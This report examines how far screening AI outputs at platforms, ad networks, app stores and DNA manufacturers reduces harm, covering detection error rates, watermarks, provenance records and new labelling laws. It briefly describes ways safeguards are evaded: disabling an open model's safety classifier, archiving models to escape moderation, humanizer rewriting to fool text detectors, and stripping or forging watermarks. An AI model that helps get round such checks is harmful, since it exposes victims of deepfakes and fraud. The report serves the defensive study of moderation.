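# How much harm is prevented by screening AI outputs where they are distributed

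## What does it mean to screen AI outputs where they are distributed?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video and designs for molecules. Some people use these outputs to do harm, for example by humiliating a classmate with a fake nude, putting a celebrity's face on a fraudulent advert, or collecting royalties on songs that only bots play. In most of these cases, the person needs someone else's service to do the harm, such as a social network, an ad network, a music service or, for a biological design, a company that manufactures DNA. Screening at the point of distribution means that the organisation running such a service inspects what comes in and blocks, hides or labels whatever it judges harmful.

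A *distribution chokepoint* is a service that much content or trade must pass through to reach people, and that can inspect and stop it. The *gatekeeper* is the organisation that runs it. *Model-level safeguards*, such as trained refusals, output filters and account bans, are protections that an AI model's developer or host applies before outputs reach a chokepoint. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the AI economy into seven stages, from chip makers to end users. They place "enabling platforms" sixth and describe them as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs.

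Services that distribute content were screening it long before generative AI, and email shows how well this can work. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in anti-spam technology, which implies that this investment cuts the spam people see by more than 99%. Email is easier to screen than most content because nearly every message goes through a provider and the provider can scan it before anyone reads it, two conditions that few other services meet.

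### One image, from prompt to viewer

A man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague might copy a photograph from her public profile and give it to an image generator with a written prompt. If the generator runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives both and can refuse the request. It can also filter the finished picture before handing it over, and close the man's account. Before any of this, it can train the model without sexual images, which makes the model bad at producing them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI took all of these measures with DALL-E 2, the image generator it launched in April 2022. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anybody used it at scale to make intimate deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered sexual images of real people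 made without their consent.

The picture is now a file on the man's computer, and the developer can no longer affect what happens to it, except through any mark the generator left in it. No gatekeeper can screen it yet, and perhaps none ever will be able to if he shows it to friends on his phone or sends it through an end-to-end encrypted chat.

Suppose someone uploads an AI-generated picture to a social network. This is the platform's first chance to screen the picture, and its best, because nobody on the service has seen it yet. The platform can check the file automatically and either refuse it or hold it until a moderator has looked at it.

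If the upload goes through, the platform's recommendation software selects which users get the picture in their feeds. The gatekeeper can leave the post up but demote it in the ranking so that almost no one sees it. Anderljung and Hazell note that Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to demote posts that came close to breaking its rules.

Once people have started viewing the post, the platform can still add a label or a warning. Any viewer can report the post, and so can the woman in the picture if she learns of it. Removing it at this point spares her further views of the post, but doesn't undo earlier views or delete the copies people saved.

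Anderljung and Hazell call this kind of sequence the Misuse Chain, in which somebody acquires the capabilities to misuse AI, the misuse causes harm by some route, and society responds. Developers work mostly on the first link, gatekeepers mostly on the second, and the police and the courts on the third. Anderljung and Hazell expect action at the later links to be better targeted because more facts are known by then. In this case, the developer of the generator had a photograph and a prompt, while the social network has the caption, the account's history and perhaps a complaint from the woman herself.

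A DNA manufacturer can screen an AI-generated biological design, much as a platform can screen an image in its feed. The manufacturer gets the order before anything physical exists, so refusing it can prevent all of the harm, provided the customer finds no other supplier.

### Who the gatekeepers are and what they can do

Social networks are the gatekeepers most people think of, but the same reasoning applies to any company that an output must pass through before it can have an effect.

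| Gatekeeper | What passes through it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks and video sites | Posts, pictures, clips | Block at upload, remove, demote, label, close accounts, cut off a creator's income |
| Search engines | Links to pages | Drop or demote a result |
| Email providers | Messages and links | Block, divert to a spam folder, warn the reader |
| Advertising networks | Paid messages | Reject an advert, verify the buyer, close the account |
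| App stores | Software, including "nudify" apps that undress people in photographs | Refuse or delist an app, withhold payment |
| Music streaming services | Songs and the plays they earn | Remove a track, leave it out of recommendations, withhold royalties |
| Marketplaces and payment companies | Goods and money | Verify the customer, refuse a sale, report a suspicious purchase |
| Model-hosting sites | AI models and modified versions of them | Refuse or remove a model |
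| DNA manufacturers | Orders for synthetic genes | Check the sequence and the customer, refuse to ship, report |

The European Union has something close to an official list of the actions online platforms can take. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for their moderation decisions in a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the form, on which a platform can choose among removing content, disabling access to it, demoting it, restricting it by age, restricting interaction with it and labelling it. Separate fields cover suspending payments, suspending the service and closing the account. Gatekeepers can also report a user to the authorities. A report does not block anything by itself, but it may lead the authorities to stop the user.

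These actions affect exposure very differently. Removal ends it on that service. Demotion shrinks the audience, but anyone with the link can still see the post. A label leaves the audience roughly unchanged and is meant to change how people react to the post. Withholding money doesn't affect exposure to the existing post but removes a reason to make another, so it can only matter when the person who made the post did so for money.

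Unlike the others in the table, model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai distribute the tools for making pictures, so they can act before anyone writes a prompt. Kamachee and colleagues treat them as a separate link in the supply chain, upstream of the social and adult sites where the pictures spread.

### Why anyone looks downstream

For many generators, nobody can enforce the simpler safeguard of having the model refuse, because a developer's controls last only as long as the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it and remove its safeguards. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 this way in August 2022, with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier to block sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues judge that these measures offered no substantial barrier. Nobody can enforce terms of use on a stranger's computer, and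 users could switch off the classifier with trivial effort.

Hobbyists and businesses then built on what they had downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for depicting particular people. Most were on Civitai, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Making one takes as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The variants were available even though the hosting sites' terms of service forbade them, so a site that bans such models does not necessarily screen for them.

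Developers of open models do have influence before release. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI filtered adult material out of the training data. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three explicit terms, they found 128 hits for the 2.x models, compared with more than 179,000 for the 1.x models and at least 300,000 for SDXL, a successor that the company appears to have trained on sexual images again. They acknowledge that changes in architecture or users' tastes may explain part of the gap, but it is more than a thousandfold, so the filter probably explains much of it. However, the 1.x models remain in circulation, and Stability AI cannot recall them.

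Closed models cause the same problem when their owners restrict them too little. In late December 2025, users edited photographs of real people with Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At the peak, Grok generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. xAI also owned the social network X, so asking X to screen the images would have meant asking the company whose model generated them.

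Another argument for screening downstream would hold even if every developer did its best. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email can be an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the language model never receives. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails, whereas an email scanner can check the link. Narayanan and Kapoor do want models to refuse to produce material that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They first listed intimate deepfakes as a second exception, but removed them because a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented. A developer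 can still refuse all nudity, and many do, accepting that this blocks some lawful pictures.

Gatekeepers can still be bad at screening. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that enabling platforms handle so many transactions that even a low error rate affects millions of them, that platforms often cannot tell whether AI had any part in what passes through them, and that users they block can move to a service that screens less. Users of model hosts have already done this. Kamachee and colleagues found a website whose purpose is to archive models and content from Civitai to evade its moderation.

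### What a screen has to go on

A platform that receives a file has four sources of evidence about it. The cheapest is a known fingerprint. In hash matching, software reduces the file to a compact code and compares it with a list of codes for files already identified as illegal or abusive. Platforms use this method for copyrighted works and known CSAM. It misses newly generated AI images because an image can be listed only after someone has found it, though the method then works against copies.

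The tool that generated a file may have marked it. Some tools hide a watermark, which is a signal in the pixels or sound. Others attach provenance metadata, a record of how the file was made. The best-known format for this is the C2PA standard. Both kinds of mark depend on the toolmaker's cooperation, which someone using a downloaded model does not have.

For new and unmarked material, the platform can use a classifier, a model that scores content by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform acts on content that scores above a threshold it sets. A lower threshold catches more harmful posts but also more innocent ones.

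The last source is user reports. They can include information that no software can extract from the file, above all whether the person in a picture agreed to it. They also come late, because someone has to see the content first. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that most platforms already act quickly once someone notifies them, with a median below 24 hours in the platforms' 2024 reports. The long delays occur before anyone notices the content.

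Some of this evidence shows whether AI made a picture, and some shows whether the picture does harm. Public debate constantly confuses the two, though an AI-made landscape is harmless and a genuine photograph leaked by a former partner is not. The European Commission's form records them separately. It lists "synthetic media" as a type of content, alongside text and video, and has another field for the kind of violation, with entries such as "cyber violence against women". A watermark bears only on whether AI made the picture. A match with a list of known abuse images shows that the picture is harmful, but not whether AI made it. A classifier can assess either, depending on what its makers trained it to detect.

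Whether AI made the content matters more for some harms than for others. If a sexual image shows a real woman who did not consent, the platform should do much the same thing whether or not AI made it. If an advert shows a well-known investor recommending a fund, the main objection is that software made the face and voice. A platform that removed everything synthetic would mostly remove lawful material, and one that looked only for generators' marks would miss content from tools that leave none.

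### Recall, precision and the base rate

Several numbers describe how well a screen works. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of posts that are harmful before screening, is 0.1%. The platform's classifier has a *recall* of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of the harmful posts, and a *false positive rate* of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

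The classifier then flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful posts and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless posts, or 9,990. Of the 10,890 flagged posts, 900 are harmful. If the platform removed every flagged post, its *precision*, the share of items acted on that were harmful, would be about 8%.

This classifier's precision is low because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces many false alarms. If one post in ten were harmful, the same classifier would make 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, for a precision of about 91%. Anderljung and Hazell propose judging an intervention partly by the ratio of its chance of correctly identifying a misuse to its chance of mistaking a legitimate use for one. That ratio is 90 in both cases, so their full formula also includes the number of misuses for each legitimate use. Anyone who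 quotes a detector's accuracy without a base rate leaves out the same information.

To remove fewer harmless posts by mistake, gatekeepers can raise the threshold for automatic removal and accept lower recall, pass flagged posts to human reviewers, or start with posts that users have reported, among which harm is more common. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%, but precision does not measure how many harmful posts stayed up.

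### From posts caught to harm averted

A screen with a recall of 90% does not avert 90% of the harm. Some of the harm never passes through the service. Some of it has happened by the time the platform acts, and some comes back by another road, an effect known as *displacement*: harmful activity that moves to another service or method after a block. A simple product takes account of all this:

**share of harm averted = share passing through the screened service × recall × share of exposure still to come when the item is stopped × (1 − displacement)**

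Suppose some kind of misuse would cause 1,000 units of harm. If 60% of it passes through the screened service, the gatekeeper can act on 600 units. With a recall of 50%, it catches the items responsible for 300. If 70% of those items' exposure is still to come when it stops them, 210 units can still be prevented. If 30% of that harm then happens elsewhere, screening prevents 147 units, or about 15% of the original total (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7).

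These inputs are illustrative, and no study measured them as a set. They show how the product of a few fairly high numbers can be modest. Improving one factor also helps less than one might hope. For example, with perfect recall and the other factors unchanged, the result is 29%.

The factor people most often forget is the exposure still to come when a post is removed. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, estimated something close to it, which they call "prevented dissemination". They used a model to predict how much engagement (likes, comments, shares) a Facebook post would collect, then estimated how much of that engagement each removal prevented. For public posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian, it was only 24–30%. An earlier study of US news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness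 of Content Moderation* (2023), found 21%, because 90% of all engagement came within 30 hours of posting. Replacing 0.7 with 0.27 in the worked example lowers the harm averted from 15% to about 6%. News posts may lose their audience faster than an intimate deepfake does, and engagement is only a stand-in for exposure, so neither 0.7 nor 0.27 is a measurement of AI misuse.

Truong and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts modelled on Twitter. They removed illegal posts at random, so that the share still online after a time *t* falls as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay before removal. Removal cut the spread of illegal content by 95–100% when the average delay was below nine hours, but cut reach and impressions by only about 60% when it was one day. Because the simulated platform eventually catches every illegal post, these percentages correspond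 to the exposure factor alone, and the 0.7 in the worked example implies an average delay of somewhat less than a day.

Real delays looked much longer. From platforms' Digital Services Act filings for 2024, Truong and colleagues estimated average delays of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. These averages cover only removals that platforms expressly classed as illegal content, which are under 1% of all removals, and more than 90% of YouTube's concern copyright. The simulation also leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts the user does not follow. Still, the gap between nine hours and 31 days is too large for these limitations to explain. A check at upload avoids the delay altogether, because nobody on that service has seen the post yet.

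The formula makes several simplifications. It treats harm as proportional to exposure, which suits a scam advert better than an intimate deepfake, where the first ten viewers may be the victim's classmates and account for most of the harm. It assumes that the items a screen catches are as harmful as the ones it misses. It gives no credit for people who never try because they expect a block, and it subtracts nothing for lawful posts that the screen takes down. The inputs also need to vary by service. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti et al., 2026) cites evidence that moderation reduces exposure to harmful content, but that the effect varies substantially across platforms and policy designs. Where a model-level safeguard has already reduced the amount of harmful output, the formula applies to what is left.

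Gatekeepers mostly publish how many items they removed. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms, covering 180 days, and the most common category was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Such a count treats a post that nobody saw the same as one that a million people saw. It rises when a platform improves its screening, but also when abusers upload more or when one of them posts the same file fifty times. It also doesn't separate grave harm from nuisance. Edelson told Northeastern Global News (2025) that the majority of the removed posts in the Facebook study were "a variety of spam".

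Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists both a count of content actioned and "prevalence", an estimate of the percentage of times that people see violating content on Facebook and Instagram. Prevalence is the better measure because it tracks what reached viewers. Estimating the harm averted would also require knowing what prevalence would have been without screening, and where the blocked material went.

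## Can a platform tell that a post was made with AI?

A platform can sometimes tell. It can be close to certain if the tool that made a picture left a mark in it, the mark survived until upload, and the platform checks for that kind of mark. Without a mark, it has to guess from the content, using software whose error rates range from almost zero to more than 50%.

### A signed record inside the file

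The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe and Meta. C2PA (2025) explains how a tool writes a provenance record, which the group calls a Content Credential. For an AI-made picture, the steps are roughly these:

1. The generator writes a series of statements about the picture, called assertions. One compulsory assertion lists what happened to the picture, such as "created" or "edited". Others can record the prompt or a source photograph.
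2. The generator computes a hash of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture. It adds this as a second compulsory assertion, which ties the record to this one picture.
3. It wraps the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. An outside authority has issued a certificate that confirms whose key it is.
4. If it is online, it can also fetch a time-stamp from a trusted service. Without one, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires.
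5. It stores the whole bundle in the file.

A platform that receives the file can check each of these steps. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one to see whether anyone has altered the picture since it was signed. It then verifies the signature and checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. If everything matches, the platform knows who signed this record for this exact picture. It doesn't know whether the record's statements are true, and C2PA says explicitly that a valid credential is not a judgement on their truth.

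The record is easy to lose because it sits in the file next to the picture data, and any program that copies only the picture leaves it behind. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often strip metadata by accident and that removing it on purpose is trivial. A platform can also strip it by compressing every upload and saving only the pixels.

Retouching the picture in a program that ignores the standard invalidates the old record, because the hash no longer matches. A program that follows the standard writes a new record that lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", which preserves the history.

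A platform therefore learns very little from a missing record. The file might be an ordinary phone photograph, an AI picture from a tool that writes no records, or an AI picture that lost its record on the way to the platform.

### A signal in the pixels

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Gowal and colleagues describe SynthID, the watermark that Google DeepMind built. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, can later score any picture for how strongly it shows the pattern. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can attach it to any generator. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

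Checking for the mark is a statistical test, because an unmarked picture can resemble the pattern by chance. In a simplified version, the encoder hides 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the decoder tries to read them back. An unmarked picture will match about 50 of the hidden bits, as coin tosses would, and only about one in 1,100 unmarked pictures will match 66 or more. A platform that counts 66 or more matches as a detection therefore has a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

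Suppose a marked picture has been compressed and resized, and the decoder misreads a fifth of the bits. About 80 of the 100 bits still match, so the platform finds the mark almost every time. If heavier processing makes the decoder misread 40% of the bits, only about 60 match, and the platform finds the mark about one time in eight. Part of the mark is still there, but the platform could find it more often only by accepting more false alarms.

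SynthID is more elaborate because it separates detecting a mark from reading the message in it. But Gowal and colleagues tune it in the same way, choosing a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 0.1% in their benchmark and then measuring how many marked pictures fall below it. They expect platforms and search engines to run decoders on most of what people share on the web. At a 0.1% false positive rate, decoders would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million unmarked pictures uploaded.

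Watermarks face deliberate attacks as well as everyday changes. An attacker may try to remove the mark from an AI picture, or to forge one on a real photograph so that it looks fake. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

### Only co-operating tools leave marks

C2PA describes adoption of its standard as "opt-in", and a watermark exists only if somebody ran the encoder. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can mark every picture before the customer receives it, but someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer can skip that step.

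Even the companies that mark their AI output have no common detector. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reviewed the tools that large companies had opened to the public by summer 2026. Google's checker looks for the SynthID watermark in content from Google's own tools. OpenAI also adopted SynthID, but its checker covers only still images and audio from OpenAI. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. ByteDance's checker covers TikTok, CapCut and the company's other apps. A platform that wanted to screen for all of these marks would need each company's decoder or its co-operation.

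Some marks also survive editing better than others. EBU reports that heavy compression or editing can defeat SynthID. It also reports that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping, which Reuters found in July. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping may destroy it.

### How often platforms label what they could recognise

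Several large platforms have promised to label AI content. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether they do. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

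Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, all made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The platforms probably failed because they could not handle every format the AI tools used. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compared the marks that the tools write with the marks that the platforms read. OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA record, but used different versions of the standard. Meta put it in an older metadata field that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the older field, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could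 not process Google's more complex version of C2PA. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. Instagram apparently read only the older field, so it could not recognise pictures from OpenAI or Google.

Engineers can fix these technical failures. IPTC recommends that every generator write the information in both formats. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

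The audits may also understate what platforms can detect, because they measure only what viewers are told. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to users. A platform could use a mark to demote a post or send it to a moderator, and an auditor looking for labels would not see that.

The audits probably make screening look better at preventing harm than it is. Indicator posted ordinary files from well-known companies' tools, most of which leave marks, and the published accounts describe no attempt to hide where the files came from. A fraudster can choose a tool that leaves no mark or try to remove the one it leaves. If half of the fraudulent AI adverts on a platform came from tools that leave marks, and the platform read marks as well as LinkedIn did, it would recognise about a third of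 all the fraudulent AI adverts, and fewer if the fraudsters tried to remove the marks. If a network made intimate deepfakes with downloaded models, the platform would recognise almost none of them, however well it read metadata.

The tools AI companies offer for detecting their own output are also patchy. California's new transparency law requires companies whose traffic exceeds a threshold to offer the public a free detector for their own output. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies above that threshold, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified all of the test images from its own generator. The law had taken effect weeks earlier, so these results may improve quickly.

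### Guessing from the words

When a post has no mark, a platform can use an AI detector, which estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Text usually has no mark, because copying it into a post removes any metadata.

Text detectors use different methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three of them in June 2026, describes GPTZero as measuring how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their prose is less surprising and more uniform than most people's. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Pangram's makers also retrain it on human texts that it had mistaken for AI, to reduce false accusations.

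Jabarian and Imas (2025), at the University of Chicago, ran the most detailed of these tests in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from news, blogs, novels, CVs, product reviews and restaurant reviews. All the passages date from before 2020, so AI is very unlikely to have written them. They had four language models write matching passages, then ran everything through the three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open-source one. They also ran the AI text through a "humanizer", a service that rewrites AI prose to look human. The ranges below run from the best to the worst result across genres and, for missed AI text, across language models as well.

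| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed | AI text under 50 words missed | AI text missed after a humanizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–22% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | no usable result | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0–44% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 0–44% | 15–95% |

Commercial detectors are very good at identifying AI text in ordinary passages that aren't too short. The common belief that AI text is undetectable probably comes partly from older tools such as RoBERTa, which wrongly flagged most of the human text in several genres and was about as accurate as guessing.

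AI use is harder to detect in short text, which is most of what people write on social media. The worst figures in the fourth column come from only a handful of news snippets, so the exact percentages mean little. But GPTZero also missed 12–13% of short product reviews by two of the four models, while Pangram missed no more than 1.5% by any of them. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of that test because it rejected some of the short passages.

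The table slightly overstates how well all four detectors do on ordinary text, because Jabarian and Imas picked each one's best threshold using the same passages they then scored. They also capped the false positive rate, which is closer to what a gatekeeper would do, and measured how much AI text each detector missed. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the AI text from any model, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero missed all of it, because its false positive rate stayed at about 0.7% across the whole range of thresholds they tried, and it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed at most 3%.

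Differences this small matter to a marketplace looking for fake reviews. Suppose it receives a million reviews and AI wrote 5% of them. At its rates for product reviews, Pangram would catch at least 49,750 of the 50,000 AI reviews and wrongly flag 4,750 human ones, so about 91% of the reviews it flagged would be AI-written. GPTZero would catch at least 47,500 and wrongly flag about 22,600, so about 68% of the reviews it flagged would be AI-written. If the fake reviewers used a humanizer, Pangram would still catch at least 95% of their reviews, but GPTZero would catch about a third.

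These results are already old for this field, and Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race. Epoch AI's test used newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It compared 495 passages by 99 human authors with 297 AI passages written in response to a plain request for a piece on a topic and 297 in which the model had to imitate a particular author's style.

Of the 297 passages written from plain requests, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each detector missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations of scientific writing, but 5% or less of the imitations of fiction. Pangram missed almost half of Gemini's scientific imitations (16 of 33).

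Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", meaning part human and part AI, and Epoch AI counted that as a miss. Counting it as a catch lowers Pangram's overall miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. Epoch AI tested only one kind of evasion, so someone who combined several might avoid detection more often.

False alarms remained rare. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Zero flags in 495 passages is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean as many as 6,000 wrong flags on a platform with a million human posts. A platform would need a far larger test before it removed posts based only on a detector's result.

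Most AI-written text breaks no rule, so a platform would seldom have reason to act against a post just because AI wrote it. Jabarian and Imas point out that current detectors can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a text or only corrected its grammar. A detector's result is most useful to a platform as one clue among several, for instance when 200 new accounts post reviews of the same kettle and the detector flags nearly all of them.

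### Guessing from the picture

Image detectors look for traces left in a picture as a by-product of generating it. But nearly every photograph online has been resized, compressed or brightened by software, which also leaves traces. Text detectors mostly don't have this problem.

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a test of five detectors in April and May 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard took 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran, all from credible sources, and used an AI tool to make two more versions of each. The tool improved the lighting and blurred the background in one version, and changed the meaning of the picture in the other, for example by adding a missile strike. NewsGuard counted a picture as flagged if a detector rated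 it at least 50% likely to be AI.

| Detector | Authentic photos flagged | Lightly edited photos flagged | Photos with changed meaning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

The fifth detector, Hive, flagged none of the authentic photographs and 27% of the lightly edited ones. Across all five detectors, 13% of the verdicts on authentic photographs were wrong.

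As the table shows, any threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Sightengine never flagged a real photograph, but it passed two-thirds of the pictures whose meaning had changed. Its founder told NewsGuard that the basic model is meant to detect pictures that are wholly AI-made or heavily edited, and that the company sells more sensitive models. AI or Not caught every seriously altered picture, but it also flagged most of the harmless touch-ups. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures, so a user who tries a second detector will often get a conflicting answer.

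Fifteen photographs is a tiny sample. A tool that made no mistakes on them could still wrongly flag up to about 18% of similar real photographs. War photographs are also unusually hard to classify. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that strong contrast, blur and odd lighting, which are often present in pictures from conflict zones, can all mislead the tool. NewsGuard also used the free or cheapest version of each detector, and a large platform would buy or build something better. The 13% is therefore not an estimate of how often a platform's own system would be wrong about everyday photographs.

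Wrongly flagging real pictures as AI-made could do serious harm in a crisis. If one in ten war pictures on a platform were AI-made, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 13% of the real ones would make about 12 wrong flags for every 10 right ones. A platform that removed the flagged pictures would take down evidence of real events.

False alarms can do harm even if the platform never acts on them. After false rumours that a missile strike had killed or seriously injured the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself in a café. Users ran it through the AI detector Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and they cited the score as proof that he was dead. Comparison with other pictures of the café showed that the video was real. Blachez and colleagues suggest that a filter or light edit to the background caused the error.

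Video detectors look for similar traces. EBU describes one that Nvidia introduced in 2026 for broadcasters, news agencies and moderators. It scores each frame for statistical irregularities, then gives a probability for the whole clip. It needs no watermark and isn't tied to particular generators, so it suits platforms dealing with unmarked video. Nvidia says the signals survive compression. EBU tried the demonstration version and reported mixed results, though this is a newsroom's impression rather than a measured error rate.

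The evidence is much weaker for video and cloned voices than for text. NewsGuard tested only still images, and results from a vendor's own lab would be a poor substitute, because a platform needs to know how a detector performs on clips that people have already cropped, re-recorded and shared, mixed in with many genuine ones. Results for text or war photographs don't measure that. They also don't measure how well streaming services' own tools detect AI-generated songs.

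### What the law now requires

Governments have mostly given up waiting for voluntary labels. The new rules put duties on generators first and on platforms second.

| Date | Where | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | China | Generators and platforms | Label AI content visibly and in metadata; platforms check for the metadata |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Generators with over a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio; offer a free checking tool |
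| 30 September 2026 | California | Any generator open to the public in the state | The same, with no minimum number of users |
| 2 December 2026 | European Union | All AI providers offering products there | Make AI output detectable |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect and display provenance data; do not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Sites that host downloadable generators | Do not knowingly offer one that fails to mark its output |

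California's law is the most detailed about marks. As amended by SB 1000, which removed the user threshold, it requires a generator's hidden mark to give the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. No current watermarking method is guaranteed to meet this standard, so much will depend on how courts interpret "feasible". The requirement does not cover text.

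SB 1000 also dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. Josh Becker, the senator behind the bill, gave one reason in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), which is that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. Viewers would be wrong to assume this when only a third, or even two-thirds, of AI posts are labelled.

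The duties on platforms start on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must check whether content carries provenance data, tell users clearly if the data identifies it as AI-made, and let them inspect the details. Large platforms include social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and messaging services that let someone reach more than 100 people at once. The duties don't apply to a site with only a few hundred thousand users, even if it hosts deepfakes.

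If platforms comply, the failures that Indicator found should become much rarer, because platforms will no longer be allowed to ignore a common format. But the duty covers only data that follows, or works with, widely adopted standards, so it might not cover a watermark that only its maker can read. The law requires platforms to inform viewers, but platforms still decide under their own rules whether to remove or demote the post.

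The EU AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Indicator reports that 82 companies signed the relevant part of a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to providing a detector, and that all providers had until 2 December to make their output detectable in some way. The Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output, including text, which California's marking requirement does not cover. Platforms have a looser obligation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce systemic risks and lists marking deepfakes as one way to do so.

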